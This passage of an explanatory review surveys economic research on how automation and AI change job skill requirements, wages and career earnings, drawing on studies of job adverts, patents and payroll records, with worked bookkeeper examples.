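| --- | --- | --- |
| Output per worker | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise needed for the remaining tasks | Rises | Falls |
| Wages | Rise | Stay the same or fall |
| Employment | Stays the same or falls | Rises |

Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. Pay fell and the number of drivers grew. Ride-hailing apps also made it much easier to become a driver, so navigation probably explains only part of both changes.

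In the formal version of the model, an occupation's pay is highest just before its expertise becomes obsolete. Each worker has a level of expertise between 0 and 1 and can do any task up to that level. Automation is measured on the same scale. In an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.6, pay rises as automation goes from 0.2 to 0.5, because machines do more of the easier work and each worker produces more. When automation reaches 0.6, machines can do the hardest task too. Anyone can then do the remaining work, so pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work. The drop would surely be less abrupt in a real occupation, but rising pay is still poor evidence that a skill will remain valuable.

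To test the model, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise that thousands of tasks require by the rarity of the words in their official descriptions, reasoning that specialists use words that other people seldom need. "Luminance", for example, is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color". Because everyday words such as "mop" can also be rare, they adjusted the scores with a list of words that ten-year-olds know. The method still underrates some executive jobs, whose tasks have vague descriptions such as "prepare plans".

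They then compared the tasks of 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018 to see which had disappeared and which were new. The results for the two kinds of change were:

| Change in an occupation | Associated change in pay | Associated change in employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | +1.8% | −5% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

The pattern also held when changes in expertise were predicted using only the routine tasks listed in 1977. Pay tended to fall in occupations where the routine tasks had required more expertise than the other tasks, and to rise where they had required less. This largely explains why routine occupations lost jobs without consistently losing pay.

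Changes in expertise are related to pay growth, but weakly. They account for about 4% of the variation that remains after allowing for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation. The model therefore helps explain why pay in two similar occupations diverged, but it is much less useful for forecasting pay in any one occupation.

Bookkeepers' employment may also have fallen for a simpler reason than a shortage of expertise. If software lets one bookkeeper do the work of two, and firms don't want twice as much bookkeeping, they will employ fewer bookkeepers. Autor and Thompson assume this doesn't happen but acknowledge that it is plausible. They also couldn't establish how much of the change in pay went to people who stayed in an occupation. Average pay rises if the less skilled bookkeepers leave, even if nobody gets a raise.

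### Two bookkeepers and one program

Freund and Mann's model follows workers with different skills in the same job. A worker's log pay depends on the average of their skills at the job's tasks, weighted by how much of the job each task takes up. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends more time on the others, so those tasks get more weight.

Suppose bookkeeping is 40% processing records and 60% dealing with clients and colleagues. Anna is 20% better than a typical bookkeeper at records and typical at everything else. Ben is typical at records and 20% better at the rest. Before automation, Anna earns about 8% more than a typical bookkeeper and Ben about 12% more. A program then takes over the records, so Anna's advantage disappears and Ben's grows to 20%. If a typical bookkeeper's pay stays the same, Anna's pay falls by about 8% of that amount and Ben's rises by about 8% of it.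 Anna and Ben would have had the same exposure score, because the score is assigned to the occupation.

Employers' records don't list such skills, so Freund and Mann inferred them from the pay and job choices of Americans in a long-running survey. If someone has worked both as a software engineer, which mostly requires coding, and as an economist, which requires coding and writing, the difference in pay helps indicate how well they write. The researchers grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 categories and used an AI model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each. A single category took up more than half the time in only 2% of occupations, so most jobs would keep at least half their work if technology took over one category.

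They then simulated what happens when language models automate information processing. Office workers who chose their jobs because they excelled at processing records lose the most. Many of them move to their next-best occupation and earn less there. Colleagues who are good at customer service or coordination stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people whom the record-keeping had kept away from these jobs. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people now do the work. The rise in bookkeepers' pay after 1980 could have the same explanation, in which case someone like Anna may not have benefited from it.

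The simulation leaves out some important responses. Workers keep the same skills for life, so Anna can't learn to handle clients. The price of each occupation's output is fixed, so newcomers don't drive down anyone's pay. Freund and Mann say they made these choices to isolate the effect of changing tasks. Their ratings of what AI can do come from research published in 2023, so the list of tasks that AI leaves to people is out of date.

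Althoff and Reichardt (2025), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, allow for both learning and changing prices. In their model, workers have manual, social, mathematical, technical and verbal skills, build them up on the job, and choose occupations partly for what they can learn there. Technology can make people more productive at a task, automate it, or simplify it so that it requires less skill. For example, a radiologist might use AI to help detect abnormalities, to screen scans automatically, and to make reports easier to write. Each use affects the value of the radiologist's skills differently.

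In their simulation, generative AI raises average wages by 24% in the long run. Wages rise by more than 40% in the bottom half of the distribution and hardly at all at the top. The entire reduction in inequality comes from simplification, which lets less skilled workers compete for jobs they previously lacked the skills to do. Pay falls in absolute terms for architects, engineers and executives. Occupations where pay falls typically gain workers, as Autor and Thompson's model would predict.

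These numbers are uncertain because they depend on AI models' ratings of what AI can do and assume that firms automate every task they can. Althoff and Reichardt found that occupations they expected to benefit began to gain a larger share of total wages after ChatGPT's release, but only about 8% of the predicted change had happened by mid-2025. Their finding that nearly everyone benefits applies to people entering the labour market, who can plan their careers around the technology. A 50-year-old engineer, by contrast, has already learned skills that are predicted to lose value.

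### Which skills do the models favour?

Under any of these models, getting faster at a task is a bad investment if software will soon do it cheaply. Beyond that, their implications for workers mostly differ. In the two-skill model, the best choice is more education, though its value depends on how many other people make the same choice. The task models provide no reason to prefer a degree as such, and a short course could be worth more if it prepares someone for new tasks or for tasks that machines do badly.

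The studies differ most on the value of expertise that takes years to acquire. In Autor and Thompson's model, learning the hardest tasks in an occupation is worthwhile because automating the easier ones makes that expertise scarcer. For a bookkeeper, this might mean learning to resolve disputed accounts or advise on tax. Althoff and Reichardt expect AI to make many expert tasks easier, which would reduce the reward for learning them. Of the five skills they consider, only mathematics becomes more valuable, and people with weak verbal skills benefit particularly. In Freund and Mann's simulation, by contrast, office workers gain from being good with customers and colleagues.

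Much of this disagreement is about what AI does to a given task, which theory alone can't settle. Tax expertise becomes more valuable if AI drafts advice that only an expert can check, but less valuable if a bookkeeper with no tax training can use the advice safely. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the same technology can do both, raising the barriers to some elite occupations while opening up others.

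In all three models, moving into a job that AI has made easier looks attractive to outsiders. But workers already in the job have good reason to dislike the arrival of newcomers, who Autor and Thompson expect will push down their pay. Freund and Mann's model rules out this effect because it holds prices fixed. A shop assistant who wants to become a stock clerk may therefore need the opposite advice from someone who has been a stock clerk for 20 years.

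A worker whose skills lose value can also look for another occupation that uses them, but Fan finds that this option is limited because AI and earlier automation each affect groups of occupations with similar skills. A bookkeeper could most easily become a payroll clerk, for example, but the same software may threaten both jobs. Fan estimates that this clustering reduces mobility by a third, and that workers recover only about 20% of their wage losses by changing occupation. Cognitive skills transfer between occupations more easily than manual ones, but this helps less because AI mainly affects cognitive work.

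The speed of change matters too. None of these models is built to show how long a newly learned skill will stay in demand, which Deming and Noray's model of careers addresses, but Fan does compare a slow transition with a fast one. Workers recover about half of their losses by moving when automation spreads gradually, and about a third if AI reaches the same scale by 2030. The same paper also gives a figure of 20%, which is a good reason not to rely on any of these numbers. But the direction makes sense, because a bookkeeper with ten years to prepare can choose among more jobs than one with two.

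## How fast do job requirements change, and what does that do to pay over a career?

Job adverts show how quickly employers start and stop asking for particular skills. They record changes within an occupation, and there are enough of them to compare what one employer asked for in the same job and city more than a decade apart. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) used adverts to measure how fast jobs change, then tested whether this change lowers the pay of workers in fast-changing jobs over their careers.

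### From adverts to lists of skills

Much of the American research relies on one company, Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies. Its software gathers adverts from job boards and employers' websites. It used about 40,000 of these sources when Deming and Noray did their research, and *Pay and Beyond* (2025) puts the number at about 65,000. The software removes duplicates and sorts each advert into fields such as job title, occupation, employer, place and required education. It then searches the text for words and phrases from a long list of skills. For example, it counts "team work" and variants such as "ability to work as a team" as one skill, according to Hershbein and Kahn's *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2016).

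Lightcast now lists more than 34,000 skills, from vague ones such as problem-solving to very specific ones such as drawing blood. When the company adds a skill, it also searches old adverts for it, because otherwise demand for the skill would appear to begin when it joined the list.

Researchers can also compile their own lists of skills from job adverts. *Skill-Driven Certification Pathways* (2025) used an open-source program to extract skills from 2.5 million adverts with a median length of 327 words, matched the results to Lightcast's list and found 11,210 different skills.

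The software makes mistakes. Hershbein and Kahn cite an audit by Carnevale and colleagues, who compared a sample of adverts with the company's records and found that the occupation, education and experience fields were at least 80% accurate. Skills are probably harder to code, since there are thousands of them.

It also isn't obvious whether to count repeated adverts. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) covers 752.6 million adverts that five Chinese platforms carried between January 2022 and June 2026, but they contain only 116 million different descriptions. Each description appeared more than six times on average. Some repeats advertised new vacancies and others advertised the same vacancy again, so a staffing agency that constantly re-posts its adverts can make a skill look more popular than it is.

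### What the adverts miss

Hershbein and Kahn cite an estimate that only 60% to 70% of American job adverts were online by 2014. Coverage varied by occupation. Computing and mathematical jobs' share of online adverts was more than four times their share of employment, while food preparation, factory work and transport were underrepresented. *Complement or substitute?* (2024) reports that construction and extraction jobs made up 1.7% of Lightcast's adverts but 4.0% of the official figures. Adverts also miss hiring by word of mouth, which is how a builder might find a bricklayer.

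Hershbein and Kahn found that this imbalance hardly changed between 2007 and 2015, so it barely distorts comparisons over time. However, it makes adverts a much better guide to accounting jobs than to cleaning jobs.

Even a complete collection of job adverts would describe the jobs imperfectly. Adverts exist to attract applicants, and *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) notes that they may be less detailed than the jobs themselves. Employers may also ask for more than they require. One that lists six computer programs may hire someone who knows four. A firm that teaches its own bookkeepers a new system has no reason to mention it in an advert until one of them leaves.

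Changes in wording can also be mistaken for changes in skills. If employers replace "teamwork" with "collaboration", a careless researcher would count one skill disappearing and a new one appearing. Adverts have also become wordier. In Hershbein and Kahn's data, 73% of adverts named at least one specific skill in 2007, compared with 91% in 2010–15. Some of that rise may have happened only because long adverts became cheaper to post, so researchers usually adjust for the number of skills listed.

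Job adverts in licensed occupations often omit skills that employers can assume applicants have. A hospital doesn't need to ask a surgeon for techniques that every medical school teaches. If the schools start teaching a new technique, the surgeon's job changes without any change to the advert. Deming and Noray acknowledge that their method may understate change in such jobs, most of which are in healthcare and education.

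Only about 35% of the adverts in *Pay and Beyond* state a salary, so economists have to combine them with other data to study pay.

### How much did jobs change between 2007 and 2019?

Deming and Noray compared 22.7 million job adverts from 2007 and 2019. They called a skill new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had been absent or 20 times rarer in 2007. They called a skill old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had vanished or become five times rarer by 2019. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but other cut-offs gave similar results.

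Among adverts by the same employer for the same occupation, about 29% listed at least one new skill in 2019. The share was 47% in computing and mathematical jobs and below 20% in education, law and social services. Skills also went out of date faster in computing, where about 16% of 2007 adverts listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019.

Specific software accounts for about a third of the turnover. Python and R were among the fastest-growing requirements, while demand fell for programs such as QuarkXPress and Adobe Flash. Employers also began asking for skills in social media and digital marketing, and asked less often for print advertising and analogue design.

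To compare whole occupations, Deming and Noray used a broader measure:

skill change = the sum, over all skills, of | share of adverts asking for the skill in 2019 − share in 2007 |

The vertical bars mean that a fall counts as much as a rise. Suppose adverts for bookkeepers only ever mention three skills:

| Skill | Share of adverts, 2007 | Share of adverts, 2019 | Absolute change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
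| Accounting | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Typing | 40% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Online accounting software | 0% | 30% | 0.3 |
| **Skill change** | | | **0.6** |

Deming and Noray also scale the result to allow for growth in the average number of skills per advert. In the example, that average is 1.2 in both years, so no scaling is needed.

The real scores are higher because real adverts list about nine skills on average. The mean score is 3.0. Since swapping one skill for another counts twice, that is very roughly one and a half skills out of nine. The *Online Appendix for "Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers"* (Deming, 2020) has scores for hundreds of occupations, including these:

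| Occupation | Skill change, 2007–2019 |
| --- | --- |
| Web developers | 6.3 |
| All computer occupations | 4.8 |
| Accountants and auditors | 3.7 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 3.2 |
| Data entry keyers | 2.4 |
| Registered nurses | 2.4 |
| School teachers | 1.6 |
| Surgeons | 1.5 |
| All motor vehicle operators | 1.3 |
| Bus drivers | 1.0 |

Bookkeeping changed slightly faster than the average job. Data entry changed more slowly, even though it is an obvious target for automation. The score only measures changes in what employers ask of the people they still want to hire, so an occupation could lose most of its jobs and score zero.

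The ranking is plausible, but the distances between scores may be less reliable. An occupation's maximum score depends on how many skills its adverts list, so part of the gap between drivers and programmers is probably due to adverts for drivers listing fewer skills. The measure also gives every skill the same weight, so replacing one drafting program with a similar one counts as much as replacing drafting with statistics. Licensing can't explain every low score among professionals, because veterinarians also need a licence and score 4.6.

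Employers in computing and engineering ask for new skills from experienced workers about as often as from beginners. In 2019, about 41% of job adverts in these fields asked for a new skill, both for beginners and for people with at least 12 years' experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% of adverts for beginners to 24% of those requiring four or more years' experience. A programmer who learned the trade before 2007 therefore had to keep learning to remain a plausible applicant for many jobs in the field.

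### Is the pace quickening?

Newer figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Boston Consulting Group, Emsi Burning Glass (now Lightcast) and the Burning Glass Institute compared American job adverts from 2016 and 2021. For the average job, 37% of the 20 most requested skills had changed, and one in five was entirely new to that job (AlbanyCEO, *37% of the Top 20 Skills Requested for the Average US Job*, 2022). This is the best recent baseline for turnover before generative AI. Employers had predicted a similar figure, 35%, to the World Economic Forum in 2016, but the Forum asked about "core skills", so the match may be luck.

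Lightcast's *With Job Skills Evolving Faster than Ever* (2025) puts the change between 2021 and 2024 at 32%. Lightcast's *The UK Skills Revolution* (2025) gives 33% for Britain over the same three years. Simple division seems to support Lightcast's conclusion that the pace is accelerating, since 37% in five years is 7.4 points a year and 32% in three years is 10.7.

But this comparison is biased towards finding an acceleration. Some differences between any two years come from chance, fashions in wording or a different mix of employers, and these don't grow with the length of the interval. If they altered 20% of the skills in any comparison, real change would be 17 points in five years and 12 in three, or 3.4 and 4 points a year, and most of the acceleration would disappear. The starting year, 2021, is also unusual because many employers were still adapting to the pandemic.

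Occupations varied widely around the average. Lightcast reports that 75% of skills were different in the quarter of occupations that changed most. If that is an average for the group, the other three quarters must have averaged only about 18%. According to Lightcast's *Speed of Skill Change* (2025), the overall figure is an average of occupations' scores on an index from 0 to 100, so it is safer to use it for comparing occupations than to read it as a literal count of skills.

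Deming and Noray's 29% is the share of adverts that listed at least one new skill, so comparing it with the 32% doesn't show that jobs now change more in three years than they did over the 12 years of that study. If each of those adverts had one new skill among nine, new skills would make up only about 3% of all the skills that employers listed.

### Recessions speed up the change

An average rate can also mislead because requirements may change in bursts. Hershbein and Kahn studied nearly 100 million American job adverts from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, before and after the recession of 2007–09, to see whether employers raised their requirements more in places the recession hit harder.

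They predicted each city's job losses from its mix of industries before the recession and how those industries fared nationally. A city full of car factories would have a large predicted loss, whatever its own employers did. They didn't use actual losses because a local shortage of skilled workers might itself have caused some of them. They then used difference-in-differences to compare cities with large predicted losses (the 90th percentile) to cities with small ones (the 10th).

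Between 2007 and 2010, the share of adverts that stated an education requirement rose by 5.4 percentage points more in the hard-hit cities than in others. The extra rise was 5.0 points for experience requirements and about 2 points each for cognitive and computer skills. In 2007, about a third of adverts stated an education requirement in both Detroit, which was hit hard, and Pittsburgh, which was not. By 2010, the share had risen by nearly 10 points more in Detroit than in Pittsburgh.

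By 2015, unemployment in the two kinds of city had converged again, but the difference in education requirements was still 4.1 points, or 76% of what it had been in 2010. The change was just as large within occupations, so it did not come from a shift between them, such as engineers' jobs replacing clerks' jobs.

A simpler explanation is that employers get picky when many good people are out of work. Sasser Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, who used a version of the same data, found that requirements rose in harder-hit places and fell again as the labour market improved, and concluded that employers had been opportunistic. Hershbein and Kahn reply that this conclusion depends heavily on a dip in 2012, an unusual year in the data. Their own results barely changed when they allowed for the number of skilled people looking for work in each city. They also found that firms kept 60% to 70% of the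 increase in requirements they had made by 2010, even after workers became scarcer.

They think the recession pushed employers to reorganise work around new technology. Firms in hard-hit cities bought relatively more personal computers after it, and firms that invested more in equipment were also more likely to raise their requirements. The increases were largest in clerical, administrative and sales jobs, where pay in hard-hit cities then grew modestly relative to pay in other cities. Hard-hit cities also lost more factory jobs, but employers did not raise the requirements for those that were left.

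This is good evidence that something lasting happened, but weaker evidence of what it was. Hershbein and Kahn have only one year of adverts from before the recession, so they can't check whether requirements were already rising faster in cities like Detroit. An employer who discovers in 2010 that graduates will apply for a clerk's job may also keep asking for graduates out of habit. The wage growth counts somewhat against habit as the explanation, since employers would have little reason to pay more for a requirement that brought them nothing.

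If Hershbein and Kahn are right, workers' skills can lose value just when employers are hiring least. In a passage quoted in the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, they point out that many people can find their skills worth less at the same time, whereas gradual change would leave far fewer to retrain at once.

### A model of learning and forgetting the old job

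How does the speed of change affect pay over a career? Deming and Noray answer with a simple model, in which a worker's pay in year t of a career is:

pay = w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

H is the useful knowledge a graduate brings from university, a is the amount they learn in each year of work, and w is the pay for each unit of knowledge. Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year, which the worker has to learn from scratch. The first bracket grows steadily as the worker learns, while the second shrinks by a constant percentage each year.

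In a hypothetical example, two graduates both start with H = 1 and learn at the rate a = 0.1. One enters a fast-changing career, perhaps programming, with Δ = 0.06, and the other enters a slow-changing career with Δ = 0.02. The fast-changing career pays 30% more per unit of knowledge, so its pay starts well ahead.

| | Fast-changing career | Slow-changing career | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
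| First year | $65,000 | $50,000 | +30% |
| After five years | $71,600 | $67,800 | +6% |
| After ten years | $70,000 | $81,700 | −14% |

After ten years, both graduates have learned the same amount, and each has doubled the first bracket. But the graduate in the fast career has kept only 54% of the value of that knowledge (0.94¹⁰), compared with 82% for the other. The lead disappears after a little over six years, about when pay in the fast career peaks.

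The model also predicts that the ablest people will be the first to leave fast-changing careers. Suppose the 30% lead comes from a specialised degree, so that H is 1.3 in the fast career and 1 in the slow one, and w is the same in both. A quick learner (a = 0.2) would earn more in the slow career after four years, and a slow learner (a = 0.02) after six. What they learned at university matters less to quick learners because they soon learn so much else, and they gain more from a job in which knowledge keeps its value.

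This depends on strong assumptions. One is that everything a worker has learned on the job is equally useful in the new career, though Deming and Noray show that the predictions hold if only part of it transfers. Another is that workers can't choose to study harder when their job changes, whereas they can in Rosen's model. The scores from the adverts, such as 4.8 for computing, also can't be used as values of Δ, which must lie between 0 and 1, so the model can predict which careers will have flatter pay but not how much flatter.

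### What happened to graduates' pay

To test the first prediction, Deming and Noray used 2009 to 2017 data from a large census survey of American graduates aged 23 to 50. They gave each degree subject a score based on the jobs its young graduates hold. Computer science scored highest, at 4.1, followed by engineering at 3.5. Business scored 3.3, history 2.7 and education 1.8.

Early in their careers, graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than graduates in comparison subjects such as education and the humanities. By age 50, this premium had fallen to 33%. For business graduates it fell from about 38% to 20%. The premium grew with age for graduates in the social sciences and in the life and physical sciences. These comparisons allow for differences in sex, ethnicity and graduate education, among other things.

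The unadjusted averages in Deming's appendix show how the subjects converge:

| Age | Computer science and engineering | Business | Social sciences | Life and physical sciences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 | $41,937 | $34,068 | $29,625 | $24,328 |
| 30 | $74,116 | $63,764 | $64,498 | $60,017 |
| 40 | $105,691 | $88,297 | $99,640 | $109,135 |
| 50 | $115,896 | $96,823 | $108,742 | $119,021 |

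Computer scientists and engineers earn 42% more than social scientists at 23, but only 7% more at 50. Life and physical scientists overtake them at 36, partly because so many go to graduate school. Still, no group in this table resembles the hypothetical programmer whose pay peaked after six years. Average pay in computer science and engineering is almost three times as high at 50 as at 23, so these graduates hardly made a mistake in choosing their field, but their starting salaries exaggerate their lifetime advantage.

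The decline in the pay premium is tied to working in computing and engineering jobs rather than to having a degree in those fields. People with other degrees who work in these jobs start with a premium of about 40%, which falls to 20% within a decade. But the premium grows for computer science and engineering graduates who work in other fields.

The share of full-time workers with these degrees who are in computing or engineering jobs falls from 59% at age 26 to 41% at age 50. Nearly all of the drop comes from people who have moved into management outside technology.

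Deming and Noray tested whether the most able graduates leave science and technology jobs first, using two surveys that follow the same people over time and include their scores on the US military's entrance test. At 23, graduates who scored one standard deviation above average were 4.9 percentage points more likely than average scorers to work in science and technology. By 34, the difference had shrunk to 1.6 points. High scorers with a science or technology degree also earned far more than other high scorers at 23, but no more at 34. The earnings result is less certain because the margin of error on the key estimate is about as large as the estimate.

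### Could something other than obsolescence explain it?

Allowing for test scores hardly changed the premium, so it doesn't seem to matter much whether computer science attracts abler students whose advantage shows early. The comparison may also miss the most promising graduates in other subjects, who in their twenties are still studying or doing internships. To test this, Deming and Noray made the extreme assumption that missing graduates under 30 would have earned poorly if they had studied a fast-changing subject and very well if they had studied any other. The premium for computer science and engineering still declined with age, though the results for business were more fragile. Leaving out immigrants also made little difference.

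It is harder to separate the effect of age from that of graduation date, as it was in Rosen's census, because a 50-year-old engineer in 2013 also left university in the 1980s. If engineering has since begun to attract better students, older engineers would look worse even if none of their skills had gone out of date. Deming and Noray could partly check this because their two surveys cover people born about two decades apart. The test scores of science and technology students, relative to other students, did not differ significantly between the two surveys.

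They could not rule out differences in career ladders, which they say surely explain some of the pattern. Technical jobs may start with high pay but offer few promotions. An engineer who becomes a sales director at 45 may have moved because their skills were outdated, or may have been promoted. Either explanation would produce a pay premium that fades for technical jobs but not for technical degrees.

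The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), the return to applied science and technology degrees fell by more than half in the first decade of working life. In the published version, it fell by only about a quarter, from 45% to 33%, by age 50.

As a check, Deming and Noray estimated skill change back to the 1970s using classified adverts that Atalay and colleagues had collected from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. The rate of skill change in science and technology jobs more than doubled around 1980, as personal computers arrived, rose again in the mid-1980s, and fell in the 1990s. If rapid change favours people with up-to-date skills, young workers in these jobs should have done best in the 1980s.

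| Period | Extra pay of science and technology workers aged 23–26, relative to those aged 27–50 |
| --- | --- |
| 1974–1978 | Close to 0 |
| 1979–1983 | 18% |
| 1983–1988 | 24% |
| 1989–1993 | 16% |
| 1994–1998 | 8% |

The pay premium for young workers in science and technology rose and then fell, but this didn't happen for older workers in those fields or for young workers in other occupations. Career ladders are a poor explanation, since they would have had to flatten and then steepen again within 20 years. A hiring boom is a better explanation, because firms desperate for programmers may have to raise starting salaries first, whether or not the skills themselves are changing. Young technology workers also earned a large premium in 1999–2003, around the time of the dot-com boom, but Deming and Noray have no job adverts from those years to show whether skills were changing quickly then too.

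## What do workers lose when technology overtakes their skills?

Deming and Noray found that the pay advantage of fast-changing jobs fades over a career. Other economists have measured the loss more directly by following workers' earnings after an invention appears, a technology boom ends or an employer shuts down. Their results range from no fall in hourly wages to the loss of a quarter of annual earnings. An older theory about why people keep using outdated technology helps explain this range.

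### Why old technology survives

In *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and the Diffusion of New Technology* (1991), Chari and Hopenhayn model an economy in which a better technology arrives every period. Each technology requires its own skills, which people learn by working with it. Someone who moves from an old technology to a new one starts again as a beginner.

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour as an expert in an old accounting program. With a new and better program, beginners earn $25 and experts earn $40, but becoming an expert takes four years. If she switches, she gives up $5 an hour for four years and then gains $10 an hour. She breaks even after six years, so switching makes sense at 35 but probably not at 60.

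Her employer also has a reason to keep the old program, because she has no better offer in the short run and will go on running it for $30 an hour. An old technology can therefore survive for years alongside a better one. Some young people even continue to learn it, because experienced workers need assistants. Employers have to pay these assistants more than they would pay assistants in a new technology, because the skills they are learning will be worth less in the future.

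Suppose the employer drops the old program anyway. The expert's pay falls from $30 to $25 an hour (17%), while a colleague who never mastered the old program and earned $26 loses only $1. Vintage models therefore predict that a new technology will harm the best users of the old one most. This doesn't contradict skill-biased technical change, because vintage models are about pay gaps between colleagues, not between graduates and other workers.

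Violante (2002), in *Technological Acceleration, Skill Transferability, and the Rise in Residual Inequality*, added that the loss depends on how much the new technology differs from the old one. If the new program resembles the old one, the bookkeeper might start at $29 instead of $25. When technology advances faster, each generation of technology differs more from the last, and workers can transfer less of their skill to it. Violante used this to explain why pay gaps had widened among Americans with the same education and experience.

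### Matching patents to tasks and pay

In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues looked for this pattern in American earnings records. To work out which inventions affected which workers, they first had the AI model GPT-4 classify each occupation's tasks as routine or non-routine, and it classified 62% of tasks as routine. They then selected "breakthrough" patents, the top 10% on a score that is higher for patents that differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones. Finally, they measured how closely the wording of each breakthrough patent matched that of each occupation's tasks.

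They treat an invention as labour-saving if it matches an occupation's routine tasks and as labour-augmenting if it matches the non-routine ones. For example, a system for processing medical savings accounts matched the routine work of insurance claims clerks, while a system for estimating construction costs matched the non-routine work of architects. An invention can be both, as with the patent for a method of copying DNA, which matched the non-routine tasks of biochemists and the routine tasks of laboratory technicians.

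A worker's exposure in a given year is then:

exposure to labour-saving technology = routine share of the occupation's tasks × log (1 + total match between those tasks and the industry's new breakthroughs)

The formula for labour-augmenting technology is the same, but with non-routine tasks. The score depends on the industry as well as the occupation, so Kogan and colleagues can compare, say, bookkeepers in an industry that is patenting new payment systems with bookkeepers in one that isn't. Their earnings data have about 2.8 million yearly observations from 1981 to 2016, for workers aged 25 to 55.

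The table shows the estimated effect of high exposure (the 90th percentile) compared with median exposure.

| Outcome | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total pay in the occupation and industry, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Earnings of people already in the job, over five years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1.0% to −1.7% |
| Earnings of newcomers, relative to people already in the job | No clear change | +2.4% to +4.1% |

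Both kinds of technology reduced the earnings of people already in the job. For a worker earning about $50,000 a year, the sample median, the estimated loss from labour-saving technology is $5,500 to $7,250 over five years. In percentage terms, that is roughly half the effect of the Great Recession on average five-year earnings growth.

Most of these losses don't show up in occupational averages. The averages implied a loss of only about 0.4% over five years from labour-saving technology, probably because an occupation's average pay rises when its worst-paid workers leave. With labour-augmenting technology, total pay grew mainly because employers hired more people, and the newcomers' gains offset existing workers' losses.

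### Who loses from a helpful invention?

Labour-saving technology hurt workers of every age, pay level and education about equally, in offices as well as factories. The main exception was jobs that depend on dealing with people, where neither kind of technology had much effect.

The effects of labour-augmenting technology varied more between workers. It had essentially no effect on the earnings of workers aged 25 to 35, while those aged 45 to 55 fared 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points worse. It also did not harm workers who earned less than most colleagues in the same occupation and industry. But the best-paid 5% lost 4.6%, more than any group's average loss from labour-saving technology. Graduates fared slightly worse than other workers.

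This is what the vintage models predict. Kogan and colleagues explain it by supposing that each wave of technology gives some workers a new, random level of skill. Say one bookkeeper in ten gets a new level, and the average bookkeeper's work is worth $30 an hour. A bookkeeper whose work is worth $40 will, on average, drop to $30 if she is one of them, so her expected loss is $1 an hour. An average bookkeeper has no expected loss, and a weak one can expect to gain.

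High pay is an imperfect sign of skill, since some people are paid well because of a generous employer or a strong union. Kogan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared workers' pay with their employer's average and accounted for union membership. The evidence from newcomers is weaker because the sample is small, the data do not show exactly when people changed occupation, and people who choose to enter a growing occupation may differ from those already in it.

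The average loss of 2% came largely from a few workers who lost a great deal. High exposure to labour-saving technology raised the chance of "job destruction" within five years by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. Workers whose jobs were destroyed typically lost about 60% of their earnings, so these few extra cases account for around half of the average loss. Among the best-paid 5%, labour-augmenting technology raised the risk of job destruction by 3.8 percentage points.

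Earnings records do not show whether a worker was dismissed or resigned, so Kogan and colleagues count a job as destroyed if the worker changed employer and had earnings growth in the bottom fifth for that year. Because this definition includes only workers with poor earnings growth, the figures describe how the losses are spread but do not prove that layoffs caused them.

The inventions may not have caused the losses, since firms might develop labour-saving machines to replace workers who have become unusually expensive and whose pay was about to fall anyway. Kogan and colleagues found little sign that past wage growth predicted exposure. They also predicted new inventions from earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology, which are unlikely to depend on the pay of particular workers. The results were similar, though the average loss from labour-augmenting technology was no longer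 statistically clear. The differences by age and relative pay remained.

All of these losses are relative to less exposed workers. New technology can also raise productivity and pay across a whole industry. Workers in an industry whose overall exposure was one standard deviation higher earned about 2.5% more over the next five years, apart from the direct effects. A moderately exposed bookkeeper in an inventive industry may therefore still gain overall.

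### The graduates of the internet boom

Kogan and colleagues had data on patents but not on when employers started using the inventions. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) instead follows people who chose to work with a new technology while it was booming. It uses French payroll records from 1994 to 2015 to track skilled workers, meaning managers and professionals, from their first full-time job. The share who started in information and communications technology (ICT) rose from 17% to 31% in the late 1990s, then fell to 19% after the bust.

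Workers who joined during the boom started on about 5% more than similar workers who entered other industries at the same time. The premium vanished soon after 2001, and their pay kept growing more slowly. By 2015 they earned 6% less. Over 15 years, the choice cost them about 4% of their total earnings, or €18,000.

One explanation is that the boom attracted weaker candidates, who could find work only because employers were so short of workers. Another is that demand for technology workers never fully recovered. Hombert and Matray tested both explanations by looking at people who started just before and just after the boom.

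| Started work | ICT pay at entry, relative to other industries | ICT pay by 2015, relative to other industries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994–1996 | Similar or slightly higher | 6% lower |
| 1998–2001 | 5% higher | 6% lower |
| 2003–2005 | Slightly lower | No gap |

The first group chose ICT before anyone knew a boom was coming but suffered the same loss, which is evidence against weak candidates as the explanation. The last group worked in the same industry after the bust and suffered no lasting loss, which is evidence against weak demand. The losses fell on people who had built up experience during the boom.

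Only those in science and engineering jobs had unusually slow pay growth. Managers and business specialists who joined the same industry did not, which suggests that the technical skills lost value. The loss was also larger for people who started at firms with many technical staff. Almost all of it came from smaller raises within jobs, and very little from layoffs. These workers were also no less likely to be promoted.

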